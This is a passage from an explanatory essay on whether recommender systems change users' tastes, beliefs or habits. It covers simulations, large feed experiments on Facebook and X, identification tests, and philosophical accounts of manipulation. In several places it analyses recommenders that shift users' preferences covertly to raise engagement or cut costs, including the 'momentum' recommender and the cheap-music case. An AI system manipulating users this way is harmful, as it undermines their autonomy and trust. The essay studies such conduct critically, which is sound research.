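The researchers did not test these predictions on data from a real recommender, and they did not claim that the models would fit such data well. They knew of no psychological research that had found the cycles. Even if a platform found cycles in its logs, the cycles might come from satiation rather than changing tastes.

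The predictions can still help rule out bad models. Curmei and colleagues criticize an earlier model in which repeated recommendations make a user's interest in something grow without limit, which is implausible. They prove that this can't happen under their own rules.

### The momentum recommender

Their models also show how a recommender could do well on common measures of quality by changing its users. Many systems aim for both engagement and diversity. Curmei and colleagues measure engagement by the average rating, and diversity by how evenly the user's consumption is spread over the available items. They start from a standard recommender, called softmax, which chooses each item with a probability proportional to

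exp(β × predicted rating)

A higher β makes the system favor the items with the best predicted ratings, which reduces variety. For users whose tastes never change, no other rule can provide more variety than this one at the same average rating.

The researchers then restricted which items the system could recommend. It compares its current estimate of the user's tastes with its previous one and chooses only from items that lie in the direction of the change. If its estimate for gardening has just gone up and no other estimate has changed, it recommends only videos with some gardening in them. Under mere exposure, those videos further increase the user's taste for gardening. The researchers call this a recommender "with momentum".

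In their simulation, the user's tastes circled through the range of content faster under the momentum recommender than under the standard one. Engagement and diversity were both higher because the user always saw content that suited their current tastes, and those tastes kept changing. When the researchers held tastes fixed, the momentum recommender did worse than the standard one, so its advantage came from changing the user's tastes.

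A company that tracked only these two measures would prefer the momentum recommender and might take the extra variety as a sign of a healthier feed, even though the variety builds up over the whole run and the user chooses from a restricted set at any one time. The example also complicates Russell's argument, because this system does better by keeping tastes changing than by fixing them at an extreme. But it is a simulation of one psychological effect, so we can't conclude from it whether any real platform has found such a strategy.

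### Political attitudes as a stand-in for tastes

Several large experiments have changed people's feeds and then measured both their behavior and their opinions, mostly about politics. A common measure is affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

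These experiments are better evidence about whether feeds change people at all than about whether they change tastes, because a political attitude is not a taste for a kind of content. A person can change their mind about immigration and still enjoy the same videos. Someone may also oppose a criminal investigation because of what they believe about the evidence or because of what they value, and a feed could affect either. In a reply to zdgroff, one commenter asked whether disagreement over abortion was about preferences or information, and called the line between them thin.

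### When behavior moves and attitudes do not

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October through December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the change had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

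The difference in use arose while the two groups had different feeds, so we can't tell from it whether people would have kept using the platforms less once the algorithm came back.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later argued that the algorithmic feed in this study was not always Facebook's usual one. Around the election, Facebook had made 63 temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reports. The study did not account for the changes, so for part of the time it compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

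Suppose the usual algorithm would have shown people 100 pieces of misinformation and the chronological feed 90. A cut of 24% brings the algorithm down to 76, which makes the chronological feed look worse. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy content. It also weakens the result on attitudes, since we can't tell from the study what would have happened if the usual algorithm had run throughout. But it is not evidence that the usual algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

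Another experiment from the same collaboration removed untrustworthy sources from people's feeds. This did not measurably change their beliefs, but most users had seen little of this content to begin with, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A small average effect is therefore unsurprising, and it may be a poor guide to the effect on the few people who see a lot of this content.

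*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of them, people answered a survey about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either a "slanted" system, in which three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one just watched, or a "balanced" system, which offered two from each side. In the fourth experiment, they assigned people a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

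The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but the researchers found no substantial effect on political attitudes. Their surveys could detect some changes in attitude, since the choice of first video did affect the attitudes of moderates. They surveyed people right after the session, so the experiments can't show whether the change in viewing would have lasted. The experiments also don't rule out effects of long-term exposure, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that experiments of this kind can't reliably detect very small effects.

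### Switching an algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues also gave the algorithm to people who had not been using it, and got a different result. Of the 4,965 X users in their 2023 experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people in each group switched and others kept the feed they had. The table shows the effect of switching, in standard deviations.

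| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| More conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 |

The three nonzero effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

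The feed's content may explain the shift. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organizations made up only 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one. People who switched therefore got different information about the war in Ukraine or the Trump investigations, and their views could have changed because their beliefs did. Posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged about 13,000 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed. That fits the simpler alternative to Russell's claim. In this alternative, a system shows people what tends to get a response, and their views shift as a side effect.

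Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effect lasts because of whom people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists. The researchers estimated that, as a result, these users' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Their participants had presumably followed accounts that the algorithm had suggested earlier, and the chronological feed kept showing posts from those accounts.

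The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers infer persistence from people who were already using the algorithm before the study and kept their views and the accounts they followed when it was switched off. But people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and may differ from the rest. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the contrast between the groups, though the researchers say unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it.

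The new follows don't show whether anyone's tastes changed either. A person may follow a conservative activist because they have come to enjoy that kind of post, or because they would always have enjoyed it but had not come across the account before.

### When attitudes move and behavior does not

Neither feed in the X experiment changed affective polarization, but a more targeted intervention did. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four. The ten-day study involved 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign,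 with three days of normal use followed by a week of altered feeds.

In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. By the end, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did. In a separate experiment, the extension added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

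The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports no significant change in how often people opened X, how long they spent there, or how often they liked or reposted things. Behavior may still have changed. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and a larger study might have found this difference significant.

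People answering questions inside the altered feed also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more. A survey the day after the study found no significant difference in emotions, but the change in warmth toward the other party was still present. The researchers did not follow people for longer. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain also warns against generalizing the size of the effect, because the study took place during a heated election among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

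### What short experiments can miss

An experiment that finds no change over a few weeks can't rule out slow change. Suppose a feed moves people's attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the shift would be 0.07, which an experiment as precise as the one on X would probably miss. After a year at the same rate, it would be 0.52, which is large.

But the shift might not keep growing. If a tenth of it faded each week, as in the hedonic adaptation model, it would level off at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. After seven weeks it would be about 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.07 that steady growth would produce. The two predictions would be far apart after a year, but researchers would have little idea from a seven-week experiment which one to expect.

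*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* comes closer to a test of slow change because it altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months spanning the 2024 US election. Across its five alternative rankings, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Behavior changed only slightly. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

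The effect after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, so there is no sign that such effects build up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different rankings, and one measured the gap between the parties while the other measured only warmth toward the opposing party. The six-month study also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Its designers think six months was long enough to see the full effect, because users generally adjust to an algorithm change within about three months. People may adjust how they use a platform that quickly, but a taste or a political identity could take years to change.

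## What logs alone can identify, and which tests separate the explanations

Longer experiments would help researchers detect slow changes in taste, but a longer log might not, because two explanations can fit every row equally well. Economists call this a problem of identification, the question of whether unlimited data would be enough to distinguish two explanations.

### Two models that fit the same log

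Take the user whose response rate to cooking videos rose from 20% to 40%, and suppose again that the videos are all alike. The chance of watching one is exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)), where

v = −1.39 + taste + belief

Here belief means the extra value the user expects because they think the videos are good. Taste and belief both start at 0. In one model only taste rises, and in the other only belief does.

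| | Taste | Belief | v | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both models | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |
| After, taste model | 1 | 0 | −0.39 | 40% |
| After, belief model | 0 | 1 | −0.39 | 40% |

To get the probability of a whole log, multiply these two factors together for every row:

P(system shows these items, given the log so far) × P(user's response, given the items and taste + belief)

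The first factor is the same in both models because the system reacts only to what is in the log. The second depends only on the sum of taste and belief, which is also the same in both models every day. Each possible log therefore has the same probability under both models. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the taste model twice as likely as the belief model at the start should still think so after seeing a billion rows. A model in which taste rises by 0.3 and belief by 0.7 would fit just as well.

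Habit grows with each video the user watches and decays afterward. If a taste grew and faded by the same rule, a habit model and a taste model would make the same prediction for every row of the log, so the log alone couldn't separate them.

The models make different predictions once someone intervenes. If the user was overrating the videos and accurate reviews bring belief back to 0, the response rate stays at 40% in the taste model and falls to 20% in the belief model. If the extra term is instead a habit that fades quickly, six weeks without cooking videos would distinguish it from a change in taste.

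Economists have proved a similar result for choices under uncertainty. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that different beliefs, combined with suitably rescaled values, produce exactly the same choices. In the simple case of the viewer who switched from a thriller to a comedy, either a new belief or a weaker taste could have led to her choice. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the proposed solutions all rely on data well beyond such choices.

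In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They prove the more general result that any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is chosen to match. A user who watches cooking videos may love them and choose well, hate them and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and watch automatically.

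This holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and by that measure these three explanations are simpler than a realistic account of human biases. The idea that the user hates the videos is absurd given what we know about people, but the log doesn't rule it out. The automatic viewer is harder to dismiss because automatic viewing is an extreme form of habit.

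A stable description of a user is not evidence of stable tastes either. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compares a recommender's written profiles of its users with new ones made a week later. Their similarity was 0.955, where 1 is the maximum. But about 94% of the input to the profiles hadn't changed, and the paper leaves for future work whether the profiles respond to a genuine change in preference.

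### Assumptions that would break the tie

One option is to assume we know the choice model, the formula for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues call this "almost a necessity" for inferring preferences from logs. The standard method for learning the formula from data requires users' internal states to change in a simple, linear way, which Carroll and colleagues do not expect of real people. In their simulations, a somewhat wrong formula did little damage, and designers could detect a bad one because it predicted choices less well. That check can't separate the taste model from the belief model, because both predict choices equally well. Carroll and colleagues also use "preferences" for whatever drives choices at the moment, so a belief or a habit could count as one. To separate tastes from beliefs, the formula would have to specify how each changes, and nobody knows that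 with much confidence.

Random exposure is more believable, because a platform can create it. It removes the effect of the system's selection, but it would not help in the example above, where all the videos are alike. Researchers also need to follow the same people over time. Gao and colleagues note that several earlier datasets with randomly shown items lack user IDs or timestamps. In their own study, they kept fewer than one in seven users, because the rest had seen too few random videos.

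Zielnicki and colleagues could rely on Netflix's existing random exploration because, working with the company, they could account for the information available to the recommender. Their estimates were similar when they used data from a randomized experiment. Films and series also end, so viewers have to pick something new whatever their habits. This helps measure how past viewing affects later choices.

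A third option is to find something that changes beliefs but not tastes. Telling users that a recipe leaves out the yeast might do this, but a warm review of the cook could also change tastes by making people enjoy the videos more. Choices alone can't show whether the assumption that tastes stay the same is true. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes this point about a related assumption, that a person has no personal stake in which outcome occurs. Assuming that tastes stay the same seems reasonable for plain facts and short periods.

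The least believable assumption is that the log contains all the relevant context. The news-app logs that Park studied don't even record whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day. Such a log is unlikely to record that the user has a new job or a partner who cooks.

### Two effects that faded

The sleep-reminder and phone-payment experiments show how hard this is in practice. Both had effects that lasted after the intervention ended and then faded.

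| | Sleep reminders | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Effect during the intervention | 13.8% more late-night use | 56 fewer minutes a day |
| Share left in the next three weeks | 46% | 34% |
| Share left in the three weeks after that | 34% | 21% |

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the reminders to what the recommender learned, while Allcott and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the payments to habit. Each explanation could also apply to the other experiment. The reminders may have started a habit of staying up late. The phone study included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which also have recommenders. Participants who used these apps less gave the recommenders fewer responses to learn from, so their feeds may have suited them less by the time the payments stopped. The researchers could not check whether this happened because the tracking software did not record what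 each app was showing.

Habit explains the fading more easily, because a habit stock decays on its own. In Luo and colleagues' model, the campaign corrects a mistake about the user, and nothing in the model undoes the correction. The gap between the groups could still have narrowed if the control group's feeds also improved, since the system trains on everyone's data. Luo and colleagues expect such spillovers to be small, partly because the treatment group was a small share of all users. The campaign responses may also have counted for less as newer data came in.

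Comparing browser use with Instagram use in the phone study's data would help test whether changes in the feed kept Instagram use down after the payments. Web browsers have no single feed that adapts to the user, so if browser use stayed down as much as Instagram use did, changes in the feed would be an unlikely main cause. The comparison is imperfect because people also open social media in browsers.

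### Restoring the old profile

In a better design, the platform would save every user's profile, the recommender's record of what it has learned about them, before the campaign begins. When the campaign ends, the platform would restore the old profile for a random half of the treated users and a random half of the control group.

Restoring users' profiles should remove the lasting effect if it came from what the recommender had learned, but if it came from habit, the effect should fade at the usual rate. In the first week after the sleep reminders, late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the treatment group. If the difference had been 4% among users with restored profiles, about 2.9 points would have depended on the recommender's learning. The design also needs control users with restored profiles, because an outdated profile might reduce viewing by itself. The phone study could not have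 used this design without the platforms' help.

Restoring individual profiles may not be enough. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) models how data from both groups train one shared system, which then changes what each group sees. A platform could train a separate copy for each group, at some expense, or stop updating the shared system during the test. Stopping updates only works for short tests, because the system would learn nothing about new videos.

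Web companies have a related method for measuring "user learning", the change in people's responses to a feature as they get used to it. The cookie-cookie-day method compares groups of users with different histories. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes it as the first experimental design for this purpose. A feed platform could show the same videos on the same day to people who had used a new recommender for months and to people who had just received it. If the platform had assigned people to the two groups at random, a difference in their responses would come from the months of use. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a simpler method that Microsoft uses in ordinary experiments, but seasonal changes can distort its estimates. Neither method shows whether people's beliefs, habits or tastes changed.

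### Predictions for each test

For each explanation, the next table gives the predicted response rate for the cooking user, whose rate rose from 20% to 40%, if that explanation alone is true. "Belief" means that the user came to think cooking videos were better in general. The pause takes two forms, a rest from cooking to test for habit and a rest from football to test for satiation.

| Test | Feed | Belief | Habit | Tired of football | Setting | Taste |
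|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cooking videos from the same pool as before | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recommender frozen at the old profile | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Six weeks without cooking videos | 40% at once | 40% at once | Low, then climbs | 40% or more at once | 40% at once | 40% at once, unless the taste faded |
| A month without football | 40% | 40% | 40% | Near 20% | 40% | 40% |
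| Corrected information | 40% | 20% if the belief was false | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Old setting restored | 40% | 40% | 40%, or 20% if the new setting is the cue | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Small cost, such as an extra tap | 35% | 35% | Far below 35% if a cue drives it | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Fresh rating of familiar videos | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| Random videos again, after six months of the old feed | 20% | 40% | Well below 40% | 20% | 40% if the new setting remains | 40%, unless the taste faded |

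The 35% is calculated on the assumption that the extra tap lowers v by 0.2. A larger drop would suggest that the user had been opening the videos automatically. A habit in the economist's sense would produce only the small drop.

The fresh rating is the only test in which a change in taste predicts a different result and the other explanations do not, but it relies on what the user says. The other tests can only rule out the alternatives. A good rating test would repeat the same items many times. *HorizonBench* (2026) does this with a dataset of people who rated 52 fixed items in seven surveys. Participants also predicted their later ratings and, at the end, judged which changes were temporary. Such data would be more useful for studying recommenders if it also recorded what each person's feed had shown them.

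### The cooking user's results

Suppose the platform runs these tests and finds the following:

1. The response rate to random cooking videos has risen from 20% to 30%, while the rate in the ordinary feed has risen to 40%.
2. The rise is the same in every setting. A month without football doesn't change it, and neither do accurate reviews.
3. After six weeks without cooking videos, the rate for random videos starts at 25% and climbs back to 30%.
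4. The user rates the same few familiar videos higher than before.

The rise to 30% on random videos accounts for 0.54 of the 0.98 increase in v, so the other 0.44 comes from better selection. The drop from 30% to 25% after the pause accounts for 0.25 of that 0.54, which suggests habit. A change of taste is the most plausible explanation for the remaining 0.29, given the higher ratings. Selection would then account for about 45% of the rise in the response rate, habit for 26% and taste for 29%.

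The split depends on the choice model. If the change is measured in percentage points instead, selection accounts for 10 of the 20, and habit and taste account for 5 each.

The platform could not get such precise results for one person. The user would have to see about 150 random cooking videos in each period for a rise from 20% to 30% to be twice its standard error, and the average user in Gao and colleagues' dataset saw far fewer. A platform would have to run the tests on large groups of similar users, and the group average could hide that some people changed for different reasons than others.

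### Where the tests fail

Several causes can act at once and offset one another. If a user has a habit of watching cooking videos but is also somewhat satiated, six weeks without them will weaken the habit and reduce the satiation. The two effects might cancel out, leaving the response rate at 40% on the first day back, as if the user's taste had changed. Pauses of different lengths might reveal this, since habit and satiation probably fade at different speeds.

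Some tests also change what they measure. Random videos would break up the popular combinations that slow learning in the model of Della Lena and colleagues, so users might learn something from the test that they would never have learned from the ordinary feed. A control group that sees the random videos only at the end would help measure this effect.

Delayed follow-ups are also a problem because people leave. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* points out that clicks per active user can hold steady while total engagement falls because fewer users remain. If everyone who had lost interest in cooking videos quit the app, the users remaining at six months would seem to have a lasting taste for them. Researchers should therefore count everyone they originally assigned, including those who quit.

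Restoring an old profile shows what keeps the viewing going now, but not what started it. The extra cooking videos may have created a taste that now persists without them. To find out, the platform would have to freeze the recommender for a random group of users before cooking viewing began to rise. If the other users developed a taste for cooking and this group did not, the recommender's adaptation was a cause.

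The hardest case is a habit that turns into a taste. Someone may open cooking videos automatically every evening for a year and gradually come to value them. Tests would find a habit in the third month and might find a taste in the twelfth, and both results could be right. But a habit might also persist after every pause and in every setting, and the user might conclude from all that viewing that they love cooking, and rate the videos higher. All the results would then match the taste column, even if the user found the videos no more worthwhile than before. More behavioral data would not distinguish these cases. Researchers would need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case about when a person's own report should count as evidence of what they value.

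## Where legitimate influence ends

Suppose the platform's tests correctly show that part of the user's rise from 6 cooking videos a day to 24 is a real change of taste. The platform may still have done nothing wrong, since a friend who cooks well could have changed the user in the same way. And if the tests had found only a new belief, the platform might have created that belief by lying.

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, and several of the six explanations have both an acceptable and an objectionable version:

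| What changed | Acceptable | Objectionable |
|---|---|---|
| The feed | The system finds more videos that suit the user | The system hides cooks who don't buy advertising |
| A belief | The user reads an accurate review | The thumbnail shows a dish that never appears in the video |
| A habit | The user sets a daily reminder | The app sends notifications when the user is too tired to resist |
| A taste | A cook explains a cuisine so well that the user comes to love it | Videos shame the user about their weight until they love diet recipes |

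The log does not show whether true or false information influenced the user. If a true review and a false one raise the user's opinion of a video by the same amount, the user is equally likely to watch it. Correcting the information could reveal that a belief was false, but not that anyone deliberately caused it, because the user may have misread an accurate title. Evidence of manipulation has to come from elsewhere, such as the thumbnail, the goal engineers gave the system, or a company's internal documents.

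Calling an influence manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would accept this manipulation. Conversely, an open threat can be wrong without being manipulative.

### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They call an influence covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

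Susser and colleagues argue that people can usually take an influence into account once they know about it. For example, a shopper who knows that a salesperson works on commission can discount the advice. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't do this, and may end up acting for reasons they would not recognize as their own. Susser and colleagues think this harms people even when the outcome is good. They imagine a person who has fought a bad habit for years and one day finds it gone. The person would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them.

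Most of the examples come from advertising. A doctor's advertisement on a health website is unlikely to be manipulative. It would be manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser showed it to people it suspected were depressed, only at the hours when they probably felt worst.

Nagging is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, yet people commonly call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, but this doesn't fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything.

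With recommenders, it is also unclear how much a user has to know. Almost all users know that an algorithm picks the videos, but very few know why it picked a particular one. If users had to know the reason for each video, nearly every recommendation would count as hidden. But the definition also requires that the influence exploit a weakness, and a feed that simply finds videos a user will enjoy does not do that.

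*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also drew a reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. If so, researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous, rather than assume it from the definition of manipulation.

### Influence that corrupts reasoning

Other philosophers focus on what an influence does to the target's reasoning. The simplest version is that manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal messages do, though these are less effective than people think. But this leaves out most ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips, whose targets still think about what to do before deciding. If manipulation instead included every influence that isn't strictly rational, it would cover dressing up for a date and graphic warnings about smoking.

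The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed something narrower in 1996. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters. Manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. By this definition, someone can manipulate you using only true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes, so that you pay far too much attention to a small risk. A feed that showed a nervous flyer one real crash after another could have the same effect.

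In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to pressure with his Mistake Account. His account holds that manipulation works by causing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or an action against one's own better judgment. A misleading thumbnail would cause the first kind, and an endless feed could cause the second by keeping someone watching at 1 a.m. after they had decided to go to sleep.

Peer pressure may be a counterexample. Suppose a student smokes a cigarette because his friends will mock him if he doesn't. If their approval really matters more to him than the risk of one cigarette, he has followed his own judgment and made no mistake, but his friends still seem to have manipulated him.

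To apply this account to a feed, we also need a standard for what counts as a mistake. The standard is easy to set when a thumbnail shows a dish that isn't in the video. It is much harder to set for football, because we would have to decide how much attention football deserves before we could say that a feed has drawn too much attention to it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Susser and colleagues wrote about people who use technology to manipulate others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what manipulation would mean when a system influences users in ways its designers never intended. They describe four features that a definition might use, and the difficulties with each, but don't settle on one definition.

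| Feature | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user would earn the system more reward in training | A program that teaches math has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and should |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve its goal | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | The user doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear what the user would have to know |
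| Harm | The user is worse off than they would have been without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

A system has an incentive to change a user if its actions can change the user in a way that affects its reward. In the earlier example of two videos, a system trained to get later clicks had an incentive to shift the user's tastes, but it might never learn to do so, for instance because it had too little data. An untrained system that picked videos at random could, by great luck, pick exactly the ones a skilled manipulator would.

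Intent is meant to separate flukes from a consistent pattern. Under one test that Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe, a system intended an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own model of the world and its goal. This test is hard to apply because many systems have no such model that a researcher can read.

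The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase use. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation partly by indifference to whether the method gives the target any good reason to act, so the software doesn't need to have a plan to count as manipulative. An algorithm that keeps whatever works, without checking why, seems to fit.

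A definition that required all four features would exclude some covert influence that benefits people. For example, a feed might secretly steer a user from football clips to videos about heart health because the company has found that users who make this switch live longer and keep watching. If the user becomes healthier, there may be no harm in the ordinary sense. Susser and colleagues would still object, because the user never had a chance to decide.

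### What users want to want

The heart-health example suggests asking the user. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that tracing what caused a change in preference can't show whether it was welcome. Researchers also need to know the person's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would welcome a recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushroom recipes.

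People also care about how their preferences change. Say a viewer wants to develop a taste for foreign films, and a service tells her falsely that all her friends love them. She watches a few and comes to love them too. She now has the taste she wanted, but she would probably have rejected the method. Ashton and Franklin think an ideal recommender would respect people's preferences about both what they come to like and how they come to like it. Unlike Susser and colleagues, they hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and understand how it works.

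One proposal is that a system ask for consent before it shows something that would change the user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. The system would have to predict the change, which nobody can yet do reliably for real users. A simpler idea is to let users correct the feed toward the tastes they want to have. *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis from the Netherlands, reports simulations of such a control. The control moved simulated users' preferences in the directions they wanted, but it made the recommendations less accurate and made both recommendations and preferences much more alike.

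An influence can be unacceptable even when the user endorses it. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want a stronger taste for extreme dieting videos. Carroll, Chan and colleagues accept that following some meta-preferences may be unethical. They also point out that platforms have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on them.

### Four cases

These invented cases show where the criteria disagree:

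- **The broadening service.** A music service leads a pop listener toward jazz over a year. Each song is only slightly less familiar than the one before. The service does this because listeners with broader tastes enjoy more of its catalog.
- **The cheap-music service.** Another service takes the same small steps, but toward music for which it pays lower royalties.
- **The open campaign.** A feed carries a banner stating that it aims to persuade people to eat less meat. Users can turn it off.
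- **The convert.** A user dislikes celebrity gossip and would refuse to develop a taste for it. After a year of a feed full of gossip, she loves it and is glad she does.

| | Is the influence hidden? | Does it cause a mistake? | Does it harm the user? | Does the user endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadening service | Yes, unless it explains itself | No | No | Probably |
| Cheap-music service | Yes, including the motive | Perhaps, about why the songs come up | A little, perhaps | Probably not, if she knew |
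| Open campaign | No | Only if it misleads or pressures people | Depends on the content | Depends on the user |
| Convert | Yes | Unclear | People would disagree | Not before, but afterward |

If jazz happened to be cheap, the broadening service and the cheap-music service could play the same songs in the same order. They would differ only when the listener's interests conflicted with the company's. Suppose she would enjoy one song at 7 out of 10 and another at 6, and the second costs the company half as much. The broadening service would play the first and the cheap-music service the second. A single song hardly matters, but after a year of such choices she may have come to prefer the music that costs the company least.

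The cheap-music service is manipulative on several of these accounts, even if the listener loses little. The app presents the songs as recommendations for her, so she has a false belief about why she is hearing them. If the service told her plainly that it earned more from these songs, it would be more like a waiter recommending the house wine.

By the same reasoning, the broadening service should tell its listener what it is doing. A good music teacher also takes small steps, so the steps are not suspicious in themselves, but a student knows they have a teacher. A setting labeled "broaden my taste" would remove most of the objection.

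The open campaign clearly passes the test of hidden influence, and being open may not make it much less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. Telling them that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. Evidence mattered far more, as the only version that did much worse was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

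But even with a banner, the campaign could still influence people in unacceptable ways, such as by inventing statistics or shaming them about what they eat. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence and assent to it are being persuaded, while those who know and don't assent are being coerced. A user who feels shamed by the feed, and could turn it off but doesn't, fits neither description well. The Mistake Account might fit this case better, if shame leads the user to act against their own judgment.

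### When the change creates the approval

The convert is the hardest case. The argument that her approval should count is circular:

1. A change of taste is legitimate if the user endorses it.
2. Whether she endorses it depends on her meta-preferences.
3. The feed can change her meta-preferences as well as her tastes.
4. A feed that changed both could therefore make its own influence legitimate.

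Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences. They don't know how easy this would be, though they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

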